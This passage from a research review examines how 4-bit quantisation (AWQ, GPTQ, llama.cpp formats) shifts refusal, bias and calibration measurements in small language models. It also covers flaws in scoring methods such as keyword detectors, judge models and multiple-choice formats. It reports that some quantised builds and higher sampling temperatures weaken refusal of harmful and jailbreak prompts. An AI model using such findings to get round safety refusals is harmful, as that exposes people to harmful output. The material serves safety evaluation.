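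The changes in Llama were smaller. The 4-bit build raised the projection by 0.13 and the reversed error lowered it by the same amount, as Llama's behaviour would suggest. But the doubled error lowered the projection by 0.33, even though it made Llama refuse most often. Across all the builds, compliance tended to be lower when the projection was higher, with rank correlations of −0.54 for Llama and −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B. Only Llama's correlation was significant, and only barely, so the projection cannot replace a direct comparison of the build's replies with the original's.

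## What audits of refusal and bias have found, and why they disagree

Published audits disagree about whether 4-bit builds refuse less often than the original models. In one audit, refusal collapsed in several AWQ and GPTQ builds. In another, 4-bit AWQ left most models at least as resistant to attacks as before. Studies of social bias also disagree, though less sharply. Several of these audits cover more models than Kaya's study but include fewer checks on what caused a change.

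### Large falls in refusal under AWQ and GPTQ

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether a developer can skip safety tests when a build still writes good text. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format. There are six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights, in llama.cpp formats from 16 bits down to Q2_K and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. Each combination answered 220 harmful requests and jailbreak prompts with greedy decoding, and a keyword search counted the refusals. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a report on the same data, gives these changes in percentage points:

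| Model | Baseline refusal rate | Q4_K_M | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 93.6% | −3.2 | −61.8 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.4% | −10.0 | −22.7 | −20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.1% | −4.1 | −24.5 | −47.7 |
| Phi-2 | 58.6% | −3.6 | no build | −55.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | −1.4 | −15.9 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2% | +1.4 | −14 | −19 |

In nine combinations, refusal fell by 12 to 68 points while a standard text-quality score improved or dropped by less than two points. Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ builds. The other two were a Q3_K_S build of Llama-3.2-1B and a Q2_K build of Qwen2.5-7B.

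A language model also judged the replies. By its labels, the largest change in refusal rate was 57 points for AWQ, 51 for GPTQ and under 3 for Q4_K_M. Kadadekar does not name the models that changed most. Among the four smaller models, the largest falls in judged refusal that Banterhearts lists are 37 points for AWQ and 44 for GPTQ.

Text quality did not predict refusal. Each of the 36 pairings of a quality score with a safety score correlated positively in some of the six models and negatively in others. Unrelated scores would give nearly the same result, because six random signs all agree only about 3% of the time. The mixed signs therefore don't show that quality and safety move in opposite directions in some models, but either way, a model with a good quality score still needs a refusal test.

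### Formats and software changed together

The contrast between Q4_K_M and the other two 4-bit formats may partly come from the software used to run them. Kadadekar ran all the llama.cpp files, including the baselines, in Ollama, but ran the AWQ and GPTQ builds through two Python libraries, AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ. Only the AWQ and GPTQ comparisons with the baselines therefore include any effect of switching programs.

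The chat template is the most obvious risk, because a missing template could lower refusal rates even if the weights were undamaged. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which departing from a model's template acted as a jailbreak. Ollama normally applies the template automatically, but with the Python libraries the evaluator's code has to apply it. Kadadekar does not state whether the code did so. Banterhearts used the same prompt templates for both groups, but this may mean only that the prompts were worded the same way.

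The quality scores add to the suspicion. For Llama-3.2-1B, the GPTQ build scored 27 points higher than the 16-bit baseline on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the reply. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model that much. According to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), the quality data for the AWQ and GPTQ builds came from separate runs, and a difference in prompt format or software between those runs is a more likely explanation. Banterhearts attributes the rise to longer replies to harmful prompts that the original model would have briefly refused, but the quality scores came from a separate set of ordinary tasks, such as summaries and programming, so lost refusals can't explain them.

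Different models may also have judged the replies. The label counts imply that a Qwen model judged those from the llama.cpp versions of the two Llama models, while Google's Gemma 3 12B judged those from the AWQ and GPTQ builds. The difference in judge probably matters less than the difference in software. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 replies, it agreed with Gemma on 89.9% of them, and all the cases that Kadadekar had marked as dangerous kept that status.

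Two other studies tested AWQ and GPTQ builds of the same originals and found much smaller changes. Kaya found no significant shift in the AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B, while the GPTQ build complied slightly less often. Al Hakim and colleagues found that the original Qwen2.5-7B gave safe replies to 87.1% of harmful requests in English, compared with 87.7% for the AWQ build and 87.0% for the GPTQ build. Different prompts and calibration text could account for some of the disagreement.

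However, software is unlikely to explain the whole fall. A missing template would probably affect the AWQ and GPTQ builds of one model about equally, as happened with Llama-3.2-3B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusal fell 23 points further with GPTQ than with AWQ, which suggests that at least the GPTQ build lost some of its tendency to refuse.

Giving 16-bit versions of the models the same 220 prompts in the same software would show how much refusal falls without quantisation, and could settle the matter. The test would be fairly easy to run, because Kadadekar had already loaded those versions from Hugging Face, alongside the AWQ and GPTQ builds, for a separate analysis of activations.

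### A warning sign in the wording of refusals

Kadadekar also looked for a cheaper warning sign. The original models tended to open their refusals in the same few ways, while the builds that refused less used more varied openings and longer refusals. The *Refusal Template Stability Index* combines changes in four quantities:

- the share of refusals that start with the model's most common opening
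- the share with an opening that no other refusal uses
- the entropy of the openings
- the average length of a refusal

The index scales each change to between 0 and 1 across all the builds, then adds them up, giving more weight to the quantities that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the most common opening's share fell by 33.5 percentage points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Scores below 0.10 count as low risk, and this build scored 0.43.

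Of the 45 builds, 23 scored below 0.10, and none of these was among the nine dangerous combinations or the one borderline combination. The share of unique openings alone was enough to identify nine of those ten combinations.

The validation is weak. Kadadekar chose the quantities and the cut-off using the same 45 builds. A further check recalculated the weights with one build left out at a time, but other builds of the same model stayed in the data. Even a perfect result on ten cases is compatible with a true detection rate of only 72%.

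The index also flagged all eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds, including those outside the dangerous group. If the change of software altered how the models word their refusals, the index would flag these builds whether or not rounding had harmed them. It flagged eleven of the 34 llama.cpp builds, and three of those eleven were dangerous or borderline, so the evidence within a single program rests on three cases. The evidence is also somewhat circular, because a keyword search can count a reworded refusal as a lost one.

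The index also saves little work, because an evaluator needs both the original model's and the quantised build's replies to harmful prompts to calculate it, and could use the same replies to compare their refusal rates directly. Kadadekar presents the index as a way to decide which builds need more testing, not as proof that a build is safe, and recommends recalibrating it for other software.

### Social bias: many changed answers, few changed averages

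Hua and colleagues ran ten chat models and 50 quantised builds in the same software, vLLM, with greedy decoding, on 13 bias benchmarks containing about 85,000 questions. Four of the benchmarks require free-text answers. On the other nine, which offer a fixed set of answers, they took the option with the highest geometric mean probability per token as the model's choice.

Answers changed much more often when the models were uncertain, which the study measures by entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. On BBQ, a set of questions where the correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information, 21% of answers with an entropy above 0.66 changed, compared with 6% of those below 0.33. On SocialStigmaQA, where the models were almost certain of nearly every answer, fewer than 1% changed. A benchmark can therefore look unaffected by quantisation simply because the models are certain of their answers.

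To test whether uncertainty causes the changes, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B to be more or less certain about BBQ questions and then quantised it. Quantisation changed more answers in the more uncertain versions. In an earlier abstract, they described this as causal evidence that uncertainty drives the changes. They are more cautious in the later paper, because fine-tuning may alter other properties of the model.

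The abstract also states that 4-bit builds showed four to six times as many "behavioral changes" as 8-bit ones. This refers to overall benchmark scores, not individual answers. The study calculated separate scores for categories such as age and gender, and counted how many changed significantly:

| Method | Scores that changed significantly |
|---|---:|
| Plain rounding, 8-bit | 2% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 9% |
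| AWQ, 4-bit | 11% |
| Plain rounding, 4-bit | 12% |
| SmoothQuant with plain rounding, 4-bit | 13% |

About as many of the significant changes increased bias as reduced it. All four 4-bit methods were run in the same software and gave similar results. The differences between them were far smaller than the gap between formats in Kadadekar's data, but this study included no llama.cpp builds.

Many answers changed even where the overall score did not. On BBQ and a word-association test, 13% to 14% of answers switched between biased and unbiased. On FMT10K, a set of five-turn conversations, 21% did. The last figure depends on Llama Guard, the classifier that labelled the free-text replies. A graduate student who checked 200 pairs of replies from other tests confirmed only 64% of the changes that Llama Guard had detected, so the true rate on FMT10K could be well below 21%.

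#### Opposite effects on different groups

A stable average can hide changes for particular groups. The most quoted figures from this study, both on BBQ, come from different models. Biased answers about men rose by 18.6 percentage points in a plain 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-0.5B, while biased answers about short people fell by 14.1 points, or nine of 64 questions, in a GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-14B. In the Qwen2.5-0.5B build, biased answers about women also rose, by 17.0 points, so this looks more like a general increase in bias than changes that cancel out.

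The five builds of Qwen2.5-14B, taken together, give better evidence of cancellation. Biased answers fell by 10.3 points for short people and rose by 11.0 for Nigerians. Both confidence intervals exclude zero, but they don't account for Hua and colleagues having picked out the groups with the largest changes. The two results come from only 64 and 40 questions, so they should be repeated on new questions before anyone relies on them.

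Changes in bias can also reorder models. On FMT10K, Qwen2.5-3B rose from fifth place to first when all the models used plain 4-bit rounding, while Llama-3.2-1B fell from second to fourth. These ranks allow for ties, but they also depend on Llama Guard.

#### Smaller effects in a study of critical weights

Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that quantisation consistently degrades fairness, but their individual results are mixed. Excluding the broken Gemma build, ten of the 14 builds moved closer to the ideal score on the English version of CrowS-Pairs, and five did on the French version. All but one of the English changes were smaller than two points. On StereoSet, the combined score improved in all five Qwen builds, while most of the Gemma and Llama builds lost less than one point.

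The largest loss was on Jigsaw, which tests whether a model recognises toxic comments equally well when they mention different groups. Gemma's score fell from 0.487 to 0.412 with AWQ, but the drop is hard to interpret because the original model already did no better than guessing, which would score 0.5.

Hua and colleagues also found negligible effects on the overall StereoSet and BBQ scores. But on BiasLens, which asks a model to answer while playing a member of a social group, they found significant changes in 41% of the multiple-choice scores. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about bias simply because they chose different benchmarks.

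Al Hakim and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage. They used the squared gradient to estimate how strongly each weight affects fairness and safety, subtracted its effect on ordinary text, and kept the 60% of weights with the highest scores at 16 bits. AWQ rounded the rest to 4 bits. This raised Gemma's Jigsaw score to 0.477, almost back to the original. But the average storage is at least

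0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight,

so the result is closer in size to the original than to a 4-bit build.

The method also failed to preserve the original model's behaviour. The protected build of Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to 89.1% of harmful requests in Arabic, 57 percentage points more than the original. A developer might welcome that increase, but it leaves the protected build much further from the original than the ordinary AWQ build, which differed by 7 points.

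### How sampling temperature affects the results

Most of the audits above use greedy decoding, but many people run models with random sampling. The software then divides every logit by a *temperature* before it calculates the probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even and the output more random. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) explains that a higher temperature can weaken refusal, because the model becomes more likely to choose an opening that leads away from refusing.

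Suppose a model has only two plausible ways to open its reply, and the refusal leads by 2 logits. The chance of choosing the other opening at temperature *T* is 1 / (1 + e^(2/*T*)), which is 2% at 0.5 and 12% at 1.0. If quantisation cut the lead to 1 logit, the chance at a temperature of 1.0 would rise to 27%, but under greedy decoding the model would refuse every time in both cases. A greedy test can therefore miss a weakening of refusal that matters in ordinary use.

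*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) compared the 16-bit originals of nine chat models with 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ versions at six sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged the replies, about 322,000 in all. At 4 bits, the success rate of attacks stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which was the easiest model to attack before quantisation. Its rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

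Temperature had a larger effect on individual decisions. In vulnerable models, raising it made the outcome for the same prompt much less stable, even when the average success rate changed little. Quantisation and temperature together usually did no more harm than the sum of their separate effects. This is evidence against the idea that sampling makes quantisation much more dangerous, but it comes from one study. That study also changed the quantisation method along with the number of bits, so it can't separate the effect of 4-bit storage from that of AWQ.

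Random sampling changes decisions in unquantised models too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave four models 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, a model refused in some runs and complied in others. The models may be more stable than this suggests, because a model that refuses a prompt 99% of the time still has an 18% chance of complying at least once in 20 independent runs.

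The same arithmetic can enlarge the apparent effect of quantisation. In some of its tests, *Q-resafe* (2025) generated 49 replies to each request with different sampling settings. If a test counts an attack as successful when any of 49 independent replies is harmful, and quantisation raises the chance of a harmful reply from 2% to 3%, the measured success rate rises from 63% to 78%. With a single reply per prompt, the same change would appear as a rise of one point instead of 15.

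### Sorting the disagreements

Audits usually differ in several ways at once, and each difference can change the result:

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Build | With GPTQ, Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 points less often in Kadadekar's test, but complied 5 points less often in Kaya's |
| Model | With AWQ, attacks succeeded about twice as often on SmolLM3-3B, but no more often on seven of the nine models that Prasad and Pal tested |
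| Language | With GPTQ, Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe replies fell by 5 points in English and 17 in Arabic (Al Hakim and colleagues) |
| Type of question | The same GPTQ build lost 42 points on multiple-choice safety questions, but attacks on it in one free-text test succeeded only 0.6 points more often |
| Scoring | For Llama-3.2-1B in Q2_K, refusal fell by 57 points according to keywords and by 2 according to a judge (Banterhearts) |
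| Decoding | Most audits use one greedy reply per prompt, while some tests in *Q-resafe* use 49 varied ones |
| Baseline | Kadadekar compared the two largest models with 8-bit versions and the others with 16-bit ones |

The first row alone can't show that the builds behave differently, because the two studies also used different prompts, software and scoring. Kaya's simpler explanation is that even careful audits of the same model can disagree because each build has its own rounding error.

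Some disagreement remains even within a single study, where the design is fixed. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared four quantisation methods on Llama and Mistral models, partly with human evaluators. No method was consistently best at 4 bits. Hua and colleagues also found opposite changes in different models running in the same software. Differences in study design therefore explain some of the conflicting results, but probably not all.

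Several findings recur in studies with quite different designs:

- **Direction:** 4-bit quantisation does not push refusal or bias the same way in every model.
- **Hidden changes:** many individual outcomes change even when the overall rate hardly moves, especially where the original model was uncertain.
- **Quality:** neither text-quality scores nor likelihood reliably predict a change in refusal. Kadadekar and Kaya found this with different measures.
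- **8-bit builds:** rounding only the weights to 8 bits usually changes overall rates very little. LLM.int8() is less predictable, as Abbas and colleagues found with SmolLM2-1.7B.

The evidence that Q4_K_M has only a small effect on judged refusal is narrower, coming from Kadadekar's six models and two of Kaya's. Both studies compared llama.cpp files with llama.cpp baselines. The keyword results are less reassuring, because Llama-3.2-3B lost 10 points on that measure.

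The evidence that refusal collapses under AWQ and GPTQ, like the evidence for the refusal-wording index, comes from one set of runs in which the format and the software changed together. The largest effects on particular social groups also come from a single study, often from a few dozen questions.

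## Checking whether the scoring method itself reacts to quantisation

A keyword search and a judge model can give very different estimates of how much quantisation changed refusal, as they did for Banterhearts' Q2_K build of Llama-3.2-1B. In such cases, at least one method probably made different errors on the quantised model's replies than on the original's.

Abbas and colleagues measured how much such errors matter in their eight small chat models. They scored the float16, LLM.int8() and NF4 versions on the same items using common methods, then changed one scoring choice at a time to see whether the apparent effect of quantisation changed too.

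### How scoring errors create a shift

A refusal detector can miss refusals or flag replies that are not refusals. Its *sensitivity* (*s*) is the share of true refusals that it flags, and its *specificity* (*c*) is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. If the true refusal rate is *r*, then

**measured rate = s·r + (1 − c)(1 − r).**

With a subscript 0 for the original and 1 for the build, the difference between the two measured rates is

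**measured shift = (s₀ + c₀ − 1)(r₁ − r₀) + (s₁ − s₀)·r₁ − (c₁ − c₀)(1 − r₁).**

The first term is the true shift, made smaller by the detector's errors. The other two terms are zero unless the sensitivity or specificity differs between the original and the build. These invented cases all have a specificity of 95%:

| What changes | True refusal rate | Sensitivity | Measured rate | True shift | Measured shift |
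|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Only refusal | 60% → 50% | 90% → 90% | 56.0% → 47.5% | −10 | −8.5 |
| Only the detector's error | 60% → 60% | 90% → 80% | 56.0% → 50.0% | 0 | −6 |
| Both | 60% → 65% | 90% → 80% | 56.0% → 53.75% | +5 | −2.25 |

In the second row, the build refuses exactly as often as the original but words more of its refusals in ways the detector misses, so an evaluator would wrongly report a six-point drop in the refusal rate. In the third row, the measured refusal rate falls even though the build refuses more often than the original.

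If a detector does better than chance and its error rates are the same at every precision, its errors can shrink an effect but can't create or reverse one. They can do either if the error rates change with precision. For example, keyword and judged refusal rates differ by 65 points for one of Kadadekar's Mistral-7B builds, but even a gap that large would not reverse a shift if the error rates were the same for the unquantised model.

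### Refusals that keyword lists miss

Abbas and colleagues' first refusal detector searched the first 200 characters of each reply for 30 phrases, such as "i can't" and "i'm sorry". Two people then labelled 100 replies, 90 of them to harmful requests. The detector found only 15 of the 45 refusals among those 90. It also flagged seven replies that were not refusals.

The scoring method missed some refusals because one model family wrote "can’t" with a curly apostrophe, while the list contained only straight ones. It missed others because they began after an introduction longer than 200 characters. The apostrophe fault would distort a comparison between models even without quantisation, because it would make only that family look less cautious.

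The detector found a third of the refusals in this sample, which understates its usual performance because the sample deliberately included 20 replies with these two faults. Among the other replies, it found 60% of refusals. A corrected version, which converts the apostrophes and searches the whole reply, found 36 of the 45 refusals, with nine false alarms. Across all the replies to harmful requests, the original detector flagged 91% as many refusals as the corrected one.

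Keyword lists can undercount or overcount refusals. In a check of 200 replies from 32 models, *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) found that a list of 31 phrases caught only 56% of refusals, although 93% of the replies it flagged were real refusals. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a similar pattern search counted more refusals than human annotators did. An evaluator can't simply reuse another study's correction, because the error depends on the list and on how the models write.

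#### A detector that reacted to compression

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, found that a detector's error changed substantially under another kind of compression. While a model generates text, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B on 200 harmful requests, each preceded by about 2,000 tokens of filler text, and deleted roughly 70% of the cache before the model replied.

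The refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when measured by keyword search, but barely changed, from 99.0% to 99.5%, when measured by a trained classifier. A human annotator read the 56 replies on which the two methods disagreed and sided with the classifier on 53. Most were soft refusals, in which the model declined to help without using a standard phrase.

With 4-bit weights, the same deletion also lowered the keyword rate, from 99.0% to 87.5%. But with the full cache, the 4-bit and 16-bit versions had almost the same keyword rate, so rounding the weights did not cause the problem here. The experiment shows that compression can change how a model words its refusals enough to mislead a detector, but it does not measure how often 4-bit rounding does so.

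### Adjusting the refusal rate to human labels

Abbas and colleagues also ran WildGuard, a classifier with seven billion weights that labels refusal and harmfulness separately. It found 95% of the refusals in the labelled sample, and 83% of the replies it flagged were refusals. WildGuard also did better than phrase matching in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), agreeing with human consensus on 96.3% of replies compared with 90.0%.

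Llama Guard labelled the replies as well. Finally, Abbas and colleagues used the human labels to estimate the true rates. These are the results for all eight models together:

| Measure | Float16 | NF4 (4-bit) | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusal, corrected keyword search | 58.0% | 53.3% | −4.7 |
| Refusal, WildGuard | 59.2% | 55.0% | −4.2 |
| "Safe" verdicts, Llama Guard | 65.2% | 61.7% | −3.5 |
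| Refusal, adjusted to human labels | 63.6% | 60.0% | −3.6 |
| Harmful compliance, adjusted to human labels | 28.0% | 30.6% | +2.6 |

By every method, the 4-bit builds refused less often. But counting every lost refusal as harmful compliance would nearly double the estimated safety loss. Of the 4.7-point drop in refusals that the keyword search recorded, about 2.6 points became harmful compliance, 1.0 became replies that neither refused nor caused harm, and 1.1 were replies that people would still call refusals. If the adjusted figures are right, the detector's overall error changed between float16 and 4 bits, because constant error can only shrink a shift and the keyword drop was larger than the adjusted one.

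The total also hides large differences between models. According to the corrected keyword search, SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate fell by 18.5 percentage points at 4 bits, while the rates of four of the eight models did not change significantly. Three models already refused fewer than 15% of harmful requests in float16, so their rates had little room to fall.

Some changes in refusal were visible only on harmless requests. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused nearly all the harmful requests in both float16 and 4 bits, but its refusal rate on harmless requests fell by 15.2 points at 4 bits. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, that rate rose by 22.4 points. These figures rely only on WildGuard's labels, which Abbas and colleagues could compare with human labels on just eight replies from that test.

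#### The assumption behind the narrow interval

The estimated increase in harmful compliance has a fairly narrow 95% interval, from 1.7 to 3.5 points, although it is based on only 90 labelled replies. Abbas and colleagues sorted all 12,480 replies to harmful requests into four groups, by whether the corrected keyword search found a refusal and whether Llama Guard found harm. They used the human labels to estimate the share of harmful compliance in each group, then weighted these shares by group size at each precision to get the overall rates.

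This method assumes that the share within each group is the same at every precision, so only the group sizes can change the result. For example, if annotators judged 40% of a group to be harmful, the estimate would count 40% of its members as harmful at both float16 and 4 bits. That assumption makes the interval for the change narrow. The rates themselves are much less certain, with an interval of 20.8% to 40.3% for harmful compliance at 4 bits.

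The estimated increase would disappear if harmful compliance within every group were really 2.6 points lower at 4 bits than in float16, and it would double if harmful compliance were 2.6 points higher. The 51 labelled replies from these two precisions give an estimated difference of 4.9 points, but the interval, from −23.1 to +31.0, is too wide to exclude either possibility.

The labels are also imperfect, since agreement between the annotators was only fair before they resolved their differences (Cohen's kappa was 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The fall in refusal is therefore much better established than the exact figure of 2.6 points for harmful compliance.

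#### When a correction makes the error worse

If an evaluator knows a detector's sensitivity and specificity, the first formula can run backwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for judge models:

**true rate = (measured rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).**

In the second invented case above, the correction turns the original's measured 56% into the true 60%. It also turns the build's 50% into 60% if it uses the build's own sensitivity of 80%. But if the evaluator measures sensitivity only on the original's replies and uses that 90% for both, the build's corrected rate is 52.9%, and the false drop grows from 6 points to about 7.

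The damage can be much greater when the judge is poor, because the correction then divides by a small number. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but it scored 12.7 points lower on a judge model's raw labels and 33 points lower after a correction that assumed the judge had the same error rates for both models. The divisor, *s + c − 1*, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

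Estimating the errors separately removed the false result but left an interval too wide to be useful. A method that started from labelled answers for each model got the direction right but made Gemma's lead about three times too large. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's divisor and weakening the conclusion if the divisor is small or differs between models. The same advice applies when comparing an original model with its quantised build.

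### Scoring options separately or asking for a letter

Evaluators can score multiple-choice questions in two ways. In *cloze* scoring, they add each option to the question in a separate prompt, and the answer is the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. In *lettered* scoring, one prompt lists all the options as A, B, C and so on, and the answer is the most probable letter.

According to *OLMES* (2024), a proposed evaluation standard, cloze scoring was introduced with GPT-3 because choosing an answer by its letter is not a natural task for a model trained to continue text. Cloze scoring handles options such as "none of the above" badly because the prompt doesn't list the other options.

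Cloze scores also need a rule for options of different lengths, because every extra token lowers the total log-probability. An evaluator can use the total as it is or divide it by the option's length. A third rule, PMI, subtracts the log-probability the option has without the question, so that common phrases are not favoured.

Abbas and colleagues show how much the choice matters with SmolLM2-1.7B and 2,000 items from HaluEval, a test in which the model chooses between a correct and a made-up answer:

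| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy from float16 to 4 bits | Significant? |
|---|---:|---|
| Cloze, average per token | +9.8 points | Yes |
| Cloze, sum | +0.8 points | No |
| Lettered, original order | −13.6 points | Yes |
| Lettered, average of both orders | −7.3 points | Yes |

The two cloze rules can disagree about whether quantisation changed a model's score. Suppose the correct answer has two tokens and a total log-probability of −3.0, while the wrong answer has six tokens and a total of −8.4. The correct answer has the higher total, but the wrong answer has the higher average (−1.4 against −1.5). If quantisation lowers only the wrong answer's total, to −9.6, its average falls to −1.6, and the correct answer now ranks first under both rules. The model's score on this question therefore improves when answers are ranked by average but stays the same when they are ranked by total.

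#### Two methods with almost unrelated results

To see whether SmolLM2-1.7B was unusual, Abbas and colleagues compared cloze and lettered scoring across eight models, two quantised formats and four sets of questions. The 64 changes in accuracy under cloze scoring had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with those under lettered scoring.

Even if the two scoring methods measured exactly the same effect, random error would keep their correlation below 1. Repeatedly splitting the questions into random halves and comparing the changes in each half gave a reliability of 0.70 for cloze scoring and 0.84 for lettered scoring. The highest correlation to expect is therefore about √(0.70 × 0.84) = 0.77. The observed correlation of 0.10 is far lower, so random error doesn't explain the disagreement.

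Abbas and colleagues recommend cloze scoring for small models. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, reached a similar conclusion with 26 models that each had two billion weights and no chat training. Cloze scoring tracked the models' progress during training more reliably than lettered scoring, which became more competitive in larger models. They also found that two evaluation setups, which differed in scoring method and several other choices, ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders.

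Cloze results can also be unreliable, because they depend on the scoring rule. Ten changes were significant with the average per token, but only one of them remained significant in the same direction under both the sum and PMI. Lettered scoring also has some value, since four of the eight models scored higher with it on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. These tests do not establish which rule measures the true effect of quantisation, so when the rules conflict, an evaluator can claim only an effect under a particular rule.

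The choice of scoring method also affects bias test results. On BBQ questions where the correct answer is "unknown", the unquantised Llama-3.2-1B gave that answer 0.6% of the time under cloze scoring and 47.8% under lettered scoring.

### How quantisation changes position preference

Some small models choose a letter mainly by its position. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% on HaluEval in its original order, which lists the correct answer first, but 0.5% when Abbas and colleagues reversed the options. Under cloze scoring it scored 47.6%, about the same as guessing. TinyLlama-1.1B usually chose the second option, scoring 18.8% in the original order and 80.2% in the reversed order. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. It also reports that asking models to reason step by step reduced the bias in almost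 all of them.

Quantisation changes a model's preference for the first option, which matters more than a constant preference would. With NF4, the share of prompts on which a model chose the first option changed significantly in all eight models, rising in five and falling in three, by up to 11 percentage points. The largest change on a single set of questions was a rise of 59.5 points, for SmolLM2-360M on ARC-Easy.

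TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, lists the correct answer first. A model that guesses by position therefore gains ten points if it starts choosing the first option 60% of the time instead of 50%, even though it knows nothing more. This probably explains why lettered scoring showed significant effects of quantisation in 10 of 32 comparisons on this test, while cloze scoring showed none in 48.

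In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B which items would be most useful at home in a power failure, with the options listed in four different orders. The original model chose flashlights and batteries every time. The 4-bit copy always chose option A, so it was right only once. Across all the questions, it chose A 78% of the time, whereas the original chose D most often, at 40%.

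Averaging each option's probability over the four orders cancels much of this preference. It raised the original's accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8% and the 4-bit copy's from 35.1% to 47.8%. The apparent loss from quantisation fell from 14.3 points to 7.0.

#### Separating uncertainty from a preference for a letter

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show how to split this bias into two parts without an answer key. The evaluator asks each question several times and rotates the options so that each one appears once in every position. If the model always picks the same option, its answers fall once on each letter. Only questions whose answers change with the order can make the letters uneven, so

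**unevenness over all questions = share of questions whose answer changes × unevenness among those questions,**

where unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. A model that changes its answer on 80% of questions with an unevenness of 0.1 gets the same total, 0.08, as one that changes on 20% with an unevenness of 0.4. The first is unsure of most answers, while the second rarely changes but strongly prefers a letter when it does. Calculating both parts for the original and the build shows which one quantisation affected.

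Ok and colleagues found that averaging over answer orders can make a model more consistent by making it settle on the same wrong answer. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, the correlation between the lettered and cloze changes was still only 0.13 after averaging over every rotation, so position preference doesn't explain all the disagreement between the methods.

Rerunning a test on the full-precision model can show whether quantisation created a position effect found in a 4-bit build. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of how often models give up their answers, found a non-significant effect of −7.8 points in a 4-bit Qwen3-4B. At full precision, the effect was −11.1 points and significant, so quantisation was not needed to produce it.

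### A calibration loss that was a shift towards "No"

A model has good confidence calibration if, for example, it is right on about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

The largest loss of calibration that Abbas and colleagues measured was in SmolLM2-135M on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where ECE rose by 0.154 at 4 bits. But the unquantised model was already close to chance on this task. Given one question whose answer was yes and one whose answer was no, it assigned the first a higher probability of "Yes" only 51.7% of the time. The 4-bit version did so 55.3% of the time, so it had not become worse at the task.

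The share of questions the model answered "Yes" fell from 58% to 19%, while the correct answer was yes for 62% of them. If a model answered "Yes" at random at these rates, its accuracy would fall from about 52% to 43%, close to the measured loss of 10.7 points. Favouring one answer more strongly can also raise the model's confidence, which further widens the gap between confidence and accuracy.

To test this explanation, Abbas and colleagues added a constant to the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No". They chose the constant on one half of the questions and applied it to the other. This removes a general lean towards either answer without changing how the model ranks the questions within each half. The increase of 0.154 became a decrease of 0.031. The second-largest loss, an increase of 0.037 for Llama-3.2-1B on the same test, became a decrease of 0.008. The lean towards "No"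 was a change users would notice, but not a general loss of calibration.

Across 80 comparisons, 11 changes in ECE had intervals that excluded zero, compared with about four expected by chance. ECE improved in six of these and worsened in five. In 68 of the 80, an equivalence test ruled out a change larger than 0.03.

Other studies have found more widespread effects. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports that calibration often worsened after low-bit quantisation, and that the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers shrank. Whether confidence rose or fell depended on the task. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which 4-bit GPTQ increased calibration error, and another study that corrected models' confidence after quantisation. These studies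 differ in their models, quantisers and tests, so the small effects in Abbas and colleagues' data may not hold elsewhere.

Position preference can inflate ECE in the same way as a lean towards "No". In Khan and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-0.6B, 4-bit rounding raised ECE by 0.150 when the options were presented in one order, but by 0.055 after averaging over four orders.

### Checks to run and what they cost

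Most of the checks reuse saved replies or probabilities, so an evaluator should save the full text of every reply and the raw score of every option:

| Check | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Convert curly apostrophes and search whole replies | Another text search |
| Compare the keyword search with a classifier such as WildGuard | One run over the saved replies, with about 14 GB of memory for the weights at 16 bits |
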